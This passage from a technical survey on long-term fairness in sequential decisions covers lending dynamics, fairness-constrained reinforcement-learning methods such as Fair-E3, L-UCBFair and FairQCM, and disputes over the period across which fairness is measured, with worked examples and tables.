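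The policy matters more when the groups' dynamics differ. If 25% of group B fall back each round, lending to everyone takes A to 83% but B only to 67%. A bank can equalize the shares by lending to only 40% of the people in A who are in L, which lowers A to 67%. It cannot raise B to 83% by lending, because it already lends to everyone in B.

Rateike and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. The bank maximises an objective at the stationary distribution, subject to a fairness constraint there and to the two convergence conditions. In their main experiments the objective is profit, and the groups' true positive rates may differ by at most 0.01. Other goals fit the same form, such as equal repayment rates or a minimum profit for a non-profit lender. If the problem has no solution, no policy can hold the population in the desired state under those dynamics, so either the goal or the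 dynamics must change.

### Results on credit and reoffending data

Rateike and colleagues first used credit data with four score bands, assuming that repaying a loan usually raises a person's score and that defaulting leaves it unchanged. Over 200 rounds, they compared their policy with classifiers that the bank retrained every round. The retrained classifier with a fairness constraint became fair by lending to everybody. The long-term policy reached a similar level of fairness and earned only slightly less than the unconstrained profit-maximiser. It also varied much less from round to round, and it led to the same end point from every initial population they tested.

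These results assume that the bank knows the dynamics. To see what happens when it doesn't, Rateike and colleagues simulated changes over time from COMPAS, a data set on reoffending with 5,278 people. They estimated the dynamics either offline, from past records only, or online, by deploying a policy, collecting new data and updating the policy. The online method started either without records (cold start) or from the offline estimates (warm start).

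| How the decision-maker learned the dynamics | Utility at equilibrium | Unfairness at equilibrium | Total unfairness over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 0.0489 | 0.009 | 3.3 |
| Offline | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Online, cold start | 0.0425 | 0.080 | 15.4 |
| Online, warm start | 0.0486 | 0.010 | 5.1 |

The offline policy lost less than 1% of utility, the decision-maker's average gain per person, but its unfairness was seven times the permitted 0.01. A decision-maker who checked only utility would not notice that the estimated dynamics were inaccurate. Online updates after the offline start brought unfairness back to about the permitted level.

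A policy can also be unfair on the way to its end point. In a workshop version of the paper, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) compared the policy with the true-positive constraint to one that maximised the population's repayment rate without making a loss. The second policy was fairer for about 40 rounds, so a pilot study of that length would have favoured it, but it then became highly unfair.

A one-off subsidy that raises people's scores can make the path to the end point fairer or shorter, but it can't move the end point because it doesn't change the transition probabilities. In one simulation, a shift in scores in round 3 led to a fair distribution by round 7, which stayed fair from then on. For another starting population, the shift increased unfairness and lengthened the path. Changing the transition probabilities does move the end point. When refused applicants received advice on how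 to qualify next time, the approval rate among people who would repay rose from about 81% to 94%.

### Learning a fair policy when the dynamics are unknown

Yin and colleagues argue that the dynamics of real populations are fundamentally unknown, and that a method should therefore not assume them. They use reinforcement learning. In their formulation, the state is the distribution of features, qualifications and group membership in the population, and an action is a whole classifier, for example a pair of score thresholds. Each round produces a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and a disparity $\mathcal{D}$, both between 0 and 1. The learner solves

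$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1-\mathcal{L}_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1-\mathcal{D}_t) \ge \tilde{c}$$

over $H$ rounds without discounting. The disparity can be a gap in approval rates, but it can also be a gap in the groups' qualification rates. A myopic classifier can do nothing about the second kind, because a classifier's decisions this round don't change who is qualified this round.

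No learner can guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint while it is still finding out how people respond. Yin and colleagues instead bound two shortfalls over $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each. "Regret" is the reward lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and "distortion" is the amount by which total fairness falls short of the required total. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, raises the weight on fairness when it estimates that the constraint is failing and lowers it when there is room to spare. It also adds a bonus to the estimated value of classifiers it knows little about, so that it tries them. With high probability, both shortfalls are at most of the order

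$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}$$

where $d$ is the number of features the algorithm uses to describe a combination of state and classifier. The average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

The guarantee needs several assumptions. At least one policy must satisfy the constraint with a margin. The dynamics must not change over time, and the learner must fully observe the population's state. The transition probabilities, rewards and disparities must also be linear in the $d$ features, and small changes in a classifier must have small effects on these features. Yin and colleagues say that real settings often violate such assumptions. In their experiments, a neural network estimated suitable features before the learner began.

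Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is loose for any realistic number of rounds. An episode's regret cannot exceed $H$, and the bound improves on this only when $K$ is larger than about $H^2d^3$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With $H = 150$ rounds per episode and $d = 10$ features, that is more than 22 million episodes. The algorithm may well learn much faster than the bound guarantees, as it did in the simulations, where loss and disparity fell within 2,000 iterations.

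The definition of distortion also allows extra fairness in one episode to offset a shortfall in another. If fairness is 5 units below the requirement in the first episode and 5 above it in the second, the total distortion is zero, even though the people harmed in the first episode may get nothing from the second.

### Sacrificing early rewards

Yin and colleagues also tested a deep-learning method without such guarantees, called R-TD3. It minimises $(1-t/H)\,\mathcal{L}_t + (t/H)\,\mathcal{D}_t$, summed over the episode. In an episode of 150 rounds, the disparity $\mathcal{D}_t$ has a weight of 10% in round 15 and 90% in round 135. The learner can thus allow unequal treatment early on if this leads to a better state later.

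They compared both learners with myopic classifiers that minimised the current loss, or the loss of the worse-off group, with and without a penalty for disparity. The simulated populations followed a model from evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a group. In some of the environments, accepting more people lowered the qualification rate because people had less reason to become qualified.

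With features based on census income data, the myopic classifiers drove the groups' qualification rates apart. One of them violated demographic parity more and more over time, even though its objective penalized this. From the same 16 starting points, the reinforcement learners brought both groups to high qualification rates and had a lower average loss. In a purely synthetic population, L-UCBFair gave up true positives at first and got more later. When the constraint was on qualification rates, both learners made the groups' rates equal, and R-TD3 had the lower loss.

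These experiments support the claim that giving up early rewards for a better population can be worthwhile for a learner. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the reward in the main comparisons was the share of the population that the classifier correctly accepted. This reward doesn't penalise accepting unqualified people, so a myopic classifier gains by accepting almost everybody, which lowers qualification in some of these models. A lender that loses money on defaults would be more selective and probably harder to beat.

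### A fairness term in the advantage function

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, build fairness into a standard deep-learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates the "advantage" of each action, which is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in the same state. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Yu and colleagues replace the advantage $A_t$ with

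$$\beta_0 A_t + \beta_1\min(0,\;\omega-\Delta_t) + \beta_2\min(0,\;\Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1})$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the current unfairness and $\omega$ the level they tolerate. The last term applies only when $\Delta_t$ is above $\omega$. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers design controllers that keep pushing an error back towards zero.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the gap between the groups is 0.15, and an action with an advantage of 0.06 would widen it to 0.20. With weights of 1 on the advantage, 0.5 on the gap above the tolerance and 0.5 on the increase, the penalties are 0.05 for the existing gap and 0.025 for the increase. The advantage becomes −0.015, so training makes the action less likely. The penalty for the existing gap is the same for every action in that state, so the penalty for widening the gap is the main thing that separates good actions from bad ones.

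The simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty for unfairness from the reward. Yu and colleagues object that somebody then has to choose how much profit a unit of fairness is worth, and that the learner may exploit a poor choice. Their own method still has part of this problem, since it has three weights and a tolerance to set.

They tested it in ML-fairness-gym's environments against the simpler penalty, human-designed rules, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an existing constrained learning method. The clearest result came from allocating six inspectors among sites. A site's incident rate falls by 0.1 for each inspector there and rises by 0.1 if there are none. The human-designed rule tended to concentrate inspectors on one site at a time. With five sites, sending all six to one site lowers the sum of the rates by 0.2 per round, but with ten sites it raises the sum by 0.3. In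 the ten-site simulation, incidents under this rule rose out of control. Placing one inspector at each of six sites would have lowered the sum by 0.2, and the learned policies did keep the rates under control. The modified advantage produced more reward and less unfairness than the simpler penalty. It was about as fair as CPO and took a half to a third of the training time.

The lending results were closer. The bank with the modified advantage earned more than a bank that enforced equality of opportunity but was somewhat less fair. The first bank saw only each applicant's score and group, whereas the equal-opportunity bank knew the exact repayment probabilities and score distributions. CPO was among the fairest methods but made no profit. In the vaccination environment, the modified advantage was no better than a simple penalty in the reward.

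Yu and colleagues warn that the learned policy's fairness depends on the definition they give it, and that it may be unfair by another. In the lending environment, for example, they measured the gap in true positive rates between groups, so a policy could do well on their test while the groups' credit scores diverged.

### Direct and delayed effects of a policy

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Lear and Zhang, measures how much people's qualifications grow under a policy. The policy is fair if the expected total gain is the same for both groups. The paper divides this gain into three parts, which can show why one group gains less even when a policy treats both alike.

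To do this, it uses two imaginary policies. The first refuses everybody, so its gain is what people would have gained without any loans. The second moves people through the same states as the real policy, but in each round counts only the gain they would have made if refused.

For example, a person might start with a score of 0, which doesn't change without a loan. A first loan raises it to 10. In the next round, the score rises by 3 without a loan and by 5 with one, so two loans raise it by 15 in total. The delayed effect is the 3 points that the person would gain in the second round without a second loan, because the first loan raised the score to a level from which it rises by itself. The other 12 points are the direct effect, 10 from the first loan and 2 from the second. If people's scores also changed when they never got a loan, that change would be the third part, which comes from the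 environment alone.

The direct effect is related to "benefit fairness", a criterion for single decisions. It requires that people from different groups who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If a bank's applicants in the two groups also have the same distribution of potential gains, benefit fairness makes the groups' direct effects equal. If one group contains more applicants who would gain a lot, the direct effects can differ even when the bank satisfies benefit fairness.

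Lear and Zhang trained policies in ML-fairness-gym's lending environment, with repayment probabilities fitted to two real loan data sets. They added random drift in credit scores that did not depend on the bank. Their methods left a smaller gap in qualification gains than plain PPO, Yu and colleagues' method and a method that targets the groups' score distributions. This is unsurprising, since only their methods aimed at this gap. A more useful finding is that training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. A bank has more control over whom it approves today than over what happens to people afterwards.

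Equal gains don't close an existing gap. If two groups start at 40 and 80 and both gain 10 points, the gap is still 40 points. Lear and Zhang therefore add a version that also counts the initial difference, and in their tests it brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the other methods did. Other researchers use different quantities, such as the long-term benefit rate, which compares a group's total benefits with its total need over the whole period.

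### The simulators behind the solutions

All of these methods rely on simulation. Yu and colleagues trained and tested their policies in ML-fairness-gym, as did Lear and Zhang. Wen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated loan model, and Yin and colleagues used simulated populations even though their method is meant for unknown dynamics. Rateike and colleagues took their initial distributions from real data but assumed how people respond to decisions. An optimiser therefore adds a search for good policies to the "what-if" analysis of the previous section, but somebody still has to supply the dynamics.

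Searching also makes errors in the simulator more dangerous. If a simulator overstates how much people in L gain from loans, a researcher who compares three given policies may still rank them correctly. An optimiser searches thousands of policies for the best simulated result, so it tends to pick one whose result is inflated by the error. In the two-state example, a bank that believes $q$ is 0.5 lends to everyone in L. If $q$ is really 0.05, the bank loses an average of 3.79 on each of these people instead of earning the 6.36 it expected.

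### Trial and error on real applicants

When researchers don't trust a simulator, they can train a reinforcement learner on real decisions instead, but then its mistakes affect real people. Palit and colleagues object to live trials of rules that researchers expect to fail, and their objection applies here too, because a learner has to try actions to find out whether they do harm. Under the score changes in Liu and colleagues' credit experiment, a trial loan to someone who repays with probability 0.5 lowers that person's expected score by 37.5 points. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate these methods without deploying them on actual populations, which they call potentially "practically and ethically fraught". They add that the harm may be hard to justify to the people affected, especially when the guarantees rest on assumptions that may be false.

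Rateike and colleagues raise two further problems. First, feedback is slow. Data sets typically record reoffending after two years and graduation after three to six, and a loan can run for 30 years. Their warm start used ten rounds of updates, which would take 20 years at two-year intervals. Second, with frequent updates, people with identical features get different decisions before and after an update, which can undermine trust.

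Their main reply is to learn from existing records and study a policy's whole path on a computer before using it. The records could even come from another bank with different applicants, as long as people's scores and repayments respond in the same way. This removes the need for experiments but not the risk, since the offline policy in their COMPAS test missed its fairness target by a wide margin until it was updated on new decisions. Real records also have selective labels, which Valdrighi and colleagues study in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

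Another reply is that a small trial may be better than never finding out. In the two-state example, the myopic bank could make twenty trial loans to people in L to find out whether $q$ is 0.05 or 0.5. The chance of error would be below 1%, because about one person would move up if $q$ were 0.05 and about ten if it were 0.5. The bank would lose 20 units, and in that model a failed loan leaves the borrower no worse off. If $q$ turned out to be 0.5, 60% of group B would gain access to credit they would otherwise never get. This reply is strongest when the decision-maker bears the loss from a failed trial, for example by not reporting defaults on trial loans to credit agencies. It is much weaker for decisions such as jailing a defendant, where no similar arrangement could undo the harm.

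## The case for fairness to individuals

A bank can equalise group averages and still give two people with the same standing different odds of a loan, as the parity-constrained bank did in the two-state example. If a bank owes fairness to each applicant, matching group averages do not show that it has treated any applicant fairly.

Averages can also hide who loses out. Suppose 100 Belgian men, 100 Belgian women, 100 foreign men and 100 foreign women apply to a firm. The firm hires half of the Belgian women, half of the foreign men and nobody else. Its hiring rate is 25% for men, women, Belgians and foreigners alike, yet no foreign woman gets a job. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, point out that group criteria ignore everything about a person except the sensitive features that define the groups. Palit and colleagues also found that,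 over many rounds, the same few people can collect most of a group's loans.

### Never favouring the worse option

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, define fairness as a condition on single choices. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the long-term value of action $a$ in state $s$, which is this round's reward plus the discounted value of all later rounds if the decision-maker acts optimally from then on. Let $\mathcal{L}(s,a,h)$ be the probability that a learner with past experience $h$ chooses $a$. The learner is fair if

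$$Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}(s,a,h) \ge \mathcal{L}(s,a',h)$$

in every state and every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a small $\delta$ of the user's choice. Options of equal value must have equal probability. An action here may be a choice between people, such as which of two pools of applicants a firm recruits from.

In the two-state example with $q = 0.5$, lending to a person in L is worth 6.36, while refusing for one round is worth 5.73. The myopic bank always refuses, so it is unfair by this definition. At $q = 0.05$, refusing is worth 0 and lending is worth −0.55, so the bank may refuse everyone in L forever. The bank under the parity constraint then violates the definition, because it chooses the worse action for people in L in group B 58% of the time. A policy can therefore satisfy a group criterion and fail this one, or vice versa.

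The definition forbids favouring a worse option but does not require favouring a better one. Suppose a firm makes 100 hires, and pool A is the better choice for 50 of them and pool B for the other 50. The firm could always recruit from A when A is better and toss a coin when B is better. A would then get about 75 of the jobs without the firm violating the definition. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their condition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

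Cimpean and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the long-term value in the definition is usually value to the firm, which need not match what is fair to the applicant. In fraud detection, for example, value to the firm could justify checking more customers from one continent, including innocent ones, because fraud is more common there.

### What a fair learner has to pay

If the decision-maker knows the dynamics, it can satisfy this kind of fairness without losing any reward, because some optimal policy always satisfies it. The requirement hurts performance when the decision-maker has to learn the dynamics.

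In a hypothetical chain of 20 states, one action always moves the learner a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner can find out which only by getting there. If the last state gives 0.5, both actions are equally good everywhere, and a fair learner must choose between them with equal probability. The learner cannot rule this out beforehand, so it must choose this way in every round until it reaches the last state.

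Going from state 1 to state 20 takes 19 forward moves in a row. The chance of this on any one attempt is 1 in 524,288, so the fair learner needs about a million rounds on average. A learner without the fairness condition could keep choosing the forward action and arrive in 19 rounds. With 30 states, the fair learner needs about a billion rounds.

Jabbari and colleagues use this chain to prove that, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a fair learner may need a number of rounds that grows like $k^n$ to come close to the optimal policy. For standard algorithms, the number grows only polynomially in $n$. The paper contains no experiments, and this result did not need any, because the theorem covers every algorithm that satisfies the definition, while a simulation can show only that a particular algorithm is slow. However, the theorem describes a worst case in which one wrong move undoes all progress.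 Few lenders face such a problem, and the theorem does not establish how long learning would take in an ordinary one.

Approximate-choice fairness, one of two ways the paper relaxes the condition, lets the learner favour a worse action by a probability of up to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the learner can move forward with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. It still needs about 190,000 rounds in the 20-state chain, and this number still grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

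Approximate-action fairness forbids favouring one action over another only if the favoured action's value is lower by more than $\alpha$. This helps more, because distant rewards hardly affect present values. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.5 in every round from 40 rounds ahead onwards is worth only 0.07 today, so a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ can ignore it. Learning time is then exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly how far ahead the decision-maker looks, rather than in the number of states. For two actions, $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is about 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.9, a million at 0.95 and $10^{30}$ at 0.99. Giving more weight to the future, which led the far-sighted bank to lend to people in L, therefore also makes fair learning slower.

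### How Fair-E3 works

Jabbari and colleagues also give an algorithm, Fair-E3, that achieves approximate-action fairness:

1. In a state it does not yet know well, the learner takes a sequence of random actions and records what happens. Random choice favours no action, so it is fair.
2. After enough of these sequences, the learner can estimate the state's rewards, its transitions and the long-term value of each action. It then counts the state as known.
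3. In known states, it discards every action whose estimated value is too far below the best. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is approximately fair.
4. From those actions it computes two policies, one that heads for unknown states and one that earns as much as possible in known states. It follows the first if this is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, and otherwise the second.

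The exponential cost comes from the random sequences. With $k$ actions there are $k^H$ possible sequences of $H$ actions, and the learner has to hit on the good ones by chance. The total number of rounds is at most of the order

$$\frac{n^5\,T^*\,k^{1/(1-\gamma)+5}}{\min\{\alpha^4,\epsilon^4\}\;\epsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^{12}}$$

where $T^*$ is the time the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour and $\epsilon$ sets how close to optimal the learner must get. For 20 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\alpha = \epsilon = 0.1$, this exceeds $10^{29}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. An exactly fair learner would get through the 20-state chain in a million rounds. By the same rough calculation, the guarantee for Fair-E3 becomes the better of the two only above about 110 states. The researchers did not try to make the bound tight, so the algorithm may be much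 faster in practice, but nobody could rely on the guarantee for a real decision.

Faster algorithms tend to use "optimism", favouring actions on which they have little data, as Yin and colleagues' L-UCBFair does. Jabbari and colleagues note that this often violates their condition, because a fair algorithm must treat options evenly while their value is uncertain. They apply the condition during learning because decisions made then also affect real applicants. They also see no obvious way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions without permitting discrimination against an equally small group of people.

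### Earlier and later applicants

The condition compares the options available at one moment, so it does not stop a bank from treating this year's applicants worse than last year's. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) extends Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness to people who apply at different times. In its model, the bank gives applicant $t$ a decision $x_t$ between 0 and 1, such as the size of a loan, and every applicant prefers a higher number. The distance between the features of applicants $t$ and $t'$ is $d(c_t,c_{t'})$, and $K$ sets how much difference in treatment a given distance allows.

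Fairness across time requires, for every pair of applicants,

$$|x_t - x_{t'}| \le K\,d(c_t,c_{t'})$$

Fairness in hindsight compares each applicant only with those who came before:

$$x_t \ge x_{t'} - K\,d(c_t,c_{t'}) \quad\text{for all } t' < t$$

Suppose $K = 1$, the first applicant gets a loan of 0.6, and the next applicant is at a distance of 0.2 from the first. Fairness across time requires the second loan to be between 0.4 and 0.8, while fairness in hindsight only requires it to be at least 0.4. Identical applicants must always get the same amount under fairness across time, but under fairness in hindsight later applicants may get more, though never less.

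The two rules give the bank the same average profit in the long run if it already knows how profitable each loan is, but they differ greatly if it has to learn this. Suppose all applicants are alike, and a loan of size $x$ earns $x$ on average if the market is good and loses $x$ on average if it is bad. Under fairness across time, every later loan must be the same size as the first. The safest size is 0.5, which in either market costs the bank 0.5 per applicant compared with the right decision, or 5,000 over 10,000 applicants. Gupta and Kamble prove that, except in trivial cases, the loss under this rule grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

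Fairness in hindsight lets the bank start with small loans. The paper's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration (CAFE), gives everybody the same small loan $\epsilon$ until the evidence strongly favours one account of the market, then switches to the best individually fair rule that gives nobody less than $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, defaults are rare and the bank learns slowly, but a larger $\epsilon$ commits it to lending that much to bad risks for ever. If the information from a loan shrinks in proportion to its size, the best choice for $T$ applicants is $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$, and the total loss grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}\log T$. With 10,000 applicants, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 100. No policy that is fair in hindsight can do much better in the worst case. Without any fairness rule, the bank in the paper's version of this example could make one full-sized loan, learn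 everything from the result, and lose at most 1.

These results also rest entirely on proof. The proofs assume that applicants come from a fixed distribution, so there is no feedback loop.

Fairness in hindsight also disadvantages people who apply while the bank is still learning. A reliable borrower who applies during the trial phase gets 1% of a full loan, and the definition allows an identical person to get the full loan later. Gupta and Kamble compare this to legal precedent, and to new laws, which seldom change past rulings. The comparison is weaker in a recession, when a bank would have to keep lending identical applicants as much as it did in the boom. Letting $K$ grow with time can reduce the influence of old decisions, but not for identical applicants, because the distance between them is 0.

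### Fairness that depends on the past

Under either rule, how a bank should treat the next applicant depends on its earlier loans, which are not part of the applicant's own state. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) argue that fairness among several people is often non-Markovian in this sense. Their running example is a server who hands out 24 doughnuts, one at a time, to three children, A, B and C. The children eat each doughnut immediately, so nobody can tell whose turn it is by looking at the counter.

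To judge fairness, one needs a status for each person, here the number of doughnuts so far, and a way to turn these statuses into a score. The definitions differ in when they apply the score:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end of the process.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every 12 minutes.
- Anytime fairness looks after every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever a chosen condition holds, such as each time the server has handed out another dozen.

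The periodic and bounded checks in these examples coincide if the server hands out one doughnut a minute, but differ if the oven is sometimes late. The table shows the largest gap between any two children for three ways of serving.

| Order of serving | At the end | After each dozen | At any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight to A, then eight to B, then eight to C | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Four to each child in turn, twice | 0 | 0 | 4 |
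| One to each child in turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Timing matters more for vaccines. Two countries may each receive 40,000 doses over four months, but if one gets all of its doses in the first two months, people in the other go unprotected for longer. If fairness is checked only once, at a known date, an algorithm could also behave fairly until then and with bias afterwards, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes. The paper uses periodic fairness to address this.

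Even a check after every step can miss a person who always comes second. Serving two children in the order A, B, A, B produces gaps of 1, 0, 1 and 0 servings between them, and so does A, B, B, A. A score based on the size of the gap cannot distinguish these orders, even though A is ahead both times in the first and each child is ahead once in the second. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define a running total for each person, which adds up how far that person was above or below the average at each step. In the first order, the totals are +1 for A and −1 for B. In the second, they are 0 for both.

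### Adding memory to the state

The server can solve the problem by keeping a tally of how many doughnuts each person has had. A state that includes this tally and who is at the counter is enough to judge fairness. If the fairness score also adds up over rounds, as a reward does, standard methods for Markov decision processes can find the best policy. For periodic checks, the state must also include the time until the next check.

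Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the statuses take only finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work them out from the history. A tally that can grow without limit does not meet these conditions, although it causes no problem in a process with a fixed end.

Memory makes the problem much larger. The paper's simulated shop has five customers, each either at the counter or not, which gives 32 states. Over 100 rounds there are about 97 million possible tallies, so the state with memory has about 3 billion values, too many for a learner to visit one by one.

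The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, reduces this burden by reusing experience. The tally does not affect what happens when the server offers a customer a doughnut. After one real step with a tally of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the learner can therefore work out where the same step would have led from a tally of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. In the shop simulation, it generates up to 32 of these imagined experiences per step.

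A theorem guarantees that the simplest version of FairQCM eventually finds the best policy, but it does not cover how long this takes or the version with a neural network, so the researchers needed simulation for those questions. In the simulated doughnut shop, each customer was at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer was wasted. FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than learners that kept a tally without imagined experiences. It also did better than a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember, although that network stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

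The lending simulation had four applicants, two in each group, with starting repayment probabilities of 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. A repaid loan raised an applicant's probability by 0.1 and a default lowered it by 0.1. Over 40 rounds, all the learners reached the required profit margin of 10%, and FairQCM kept the groups' loan totals closest together. With only four applicants, the simulation tests the algorithm more than it tests lending. The fairness score adds up the loans within each group, so a bank could give all of group A's loans to one member without changing the score.

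### Measuring groups and individuals together

Cimpean and colleagues also keep a history of decisions, but they use it to calculate several group and individual measures at once. They add a feedback signal to the Markov decision process, such as whether a new employee turned out to be suitable. This signal may arrive late or only for some people, as with selective labels. Comparing every pair of people in a long history takes too much computation, since 1,000 people form about half a million pairs. They therefore use a window of recent decisions. Their method learns many policies with different trade-offs, and the people responsible can choose among them.

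The trade-offs depend on who applies and how often fraud occurs, so the researchers looked for them in two simulations. In one, a firm builds a team of 100 from applicants who resemble the Belgian population. In the other, a credit card company decides which transactions to check, with customers from two continents and fraud in about 10% of transactions.

The table shows five of the hiring policies. Each figure is the distance from a perfect score, summed over a run, so lower is better. "Pairs" compares how the firm treats every pair of applicants, and "neighbours" compares each applicant's decision with those of the five most similar people.

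| Policy trained only for | Performance | Demographic parity | Pairs | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.0 | 1.1 | 135.2 | 92.2 |
| Demographic parity, first run | 35.3 | 0.4 | 54.7 | 88.5 |
| Demographic parity, second run | 35.0 | 0.3 | 144.0 | 53.2 |
| Pairs | 34.7 | 3.1 | 31.1 | 50.7 |
| Neighbours | 31.5 | 0.1 | 101.8 | 0.2 |

The two policies trained for demographic parity are nearly identical on parity and performance, but they treat individuals very differently. Which policy is better depends on which of the two measures of individual fairness is used.

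The measure for pairs is hard to interpret because it improves when the firm treats everybody the same, whether or not they are similar. It averages, over all pairs, how similar two people are minus how differently the firm treats them. The firm's decisions affect only the second part, which counts every pair equally. This conflicts with performance, because a good recruiter has to treat strong and weak applicants differently. Dwork and colleagues' original condition avoids this problem because it lets treatment differ as much as the people do.

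Cimpean and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minor when a policy pursues several goals together, but the loss seems larger in their hiring results. An agent trained only for performance earned up to 46.5 points. Of the listed policies trained for performance, demographic parity and pairs together, the best earned 18 or 21 points less than that, depending on the length of the window.

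In fraud detection, the goals were harder to reconcile. Policies with similar performance varied widely in equality of opportunity and in how closely the two continents matched in the share of flagged transactions that were fraudulent. Longer windows improved the group measures, perhaps because the company had more time to make up for earlier imbalances. As in the doughnut example, balance over a long window does not guarantee balance within any shorter part of it.

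The formula used for the distance between people also mattered. On the measure for pairs, one hiring policy scored 102 with one standard formula and 66 with another, and the researchers found that the choice mattered even more in fraud detection. They leave the choice of formula to the people responsible for each system.

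## Disputed point: what should be equal, and over what period

Analysts who agree on every loan and repayment in a simulation can still disagree about whether the bank was fair. In the 2020 lending simulation, for example, Srinivasan notes that the verdict on equality of opportunity depends on whether one judges by the number of loans group 2 receives or by its credit scores.

For example, a hypothetical bank lends to two groups, A and B, with 100 members each. In year 1 everybody applies, and the bank approves 40% of each group. In year 2 everybody in A applies again but half of B has given up, and the bank approves 80% of the applicants from each group. Each loan adds 1 unit to the borrower's wealth in A and 1.5 units in B, where people have fewer other sources of credit.

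| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, year 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Approval rate, year 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Approval rate, both years together | 60% | 53% |
| Loans per member of the group | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average gain in wealth per member | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The bank treats the groups equally in each year but unequally over both years together. The inequality is larger if the people who gave up are counted, but there is none if the groups are compared by wealth. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to measure equality in each round or over the whole period, in decisions or in later outcomes, and among applicants or everybody in the group. Static criteria leave these choices unstated because they cover only the current round's decisions about the current round's applicants.

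### Each round or the whole period

The simplest way to extend a static criterion is to measure the gap in every round and add up the gaps, as Yin and colleagues do. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) object that this weights people differently depending on when they apply. In their example, a bank receives applications from a blue and a red group.

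| | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved |
| Round 2 | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved |
| Total | 100 of 101 approved | 1 of 101 approved |

The approval rates match in both rounds, so the gaps add up to zero, although the bank approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones. If the bank instead makes its one loan to a red applicant in round 1, the totals stay the same, but the gap is one percentage point in round 1 and 100 points in round 2. A bank that minimises the sum of the gaps will therefore avoid lending to red applicants in the crowded round. Xu and colleagues call this "temporal discrimination".

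Their alternative, Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, adds up first and divides afterwards. In each round, a group has a "supply" $S_g$, the benefits it receives, and a "demand" $D_g$, the benefits it could have received. For demographic parity these are approved applicants and all applicants. For equality of opportunity they are the approved applicants who would repay and all applicants who would repay. The group's long-term benefit rate under a policy $\pi$ is

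$$\frac{\eta^S_g(\pi)}{\eta^D_g(\pi)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t S_g(s_t,a_t)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t D_g(s_t,a_t)}$$

and the policy's bias is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. With only one round, this is the static criterion again.

In the two-year example of the aggregation paradox, the undiscounted rates are 140/200 = 0.70 for group 1 and 320/400 = 0.80 for group 2, so the bank has a bias of 0.10 even though it satisfies equality of opportunity in each year.

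The definition removes temporal discrimination completely only if $\gamma$ is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loan made ten rounds after the first round counts for 35% as much as one made in the first round, so timing still matters. Xu and colleagues use undiscounted totals to measure bias in their experiments.

With plain totals, as with Yin and colleagues' measure, a surplus in one year can offset a shortfall in another. This matters less if the same people apply every year, because those the bank refused in the first year may get a loan in the second. A college has new applicants each year, so a surplus this year doesn't help the people it turned away last year. The case for checking every round is therefore stronger for a college, even if this causes some temporal discrimination.

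### Training a learner on a ratio

A ratio of totals is awkward for reinforcement learning. Standard methods work with quantities that add up over rounds, and a ratio doesn't. Its numerator and denominator do, however, so Xu and colleagues apply the quotient rule:

$$\nabla_\pi\left(\frac{\eta^S_g}{\eta^D_g}\right) = \frac{\nabla_\pi \eta^S_g}{\eta^D_g} - \frac{\eta^S_g\,\nabla_\pi \eta^D_g}{(\eta^D_g)^2}$$

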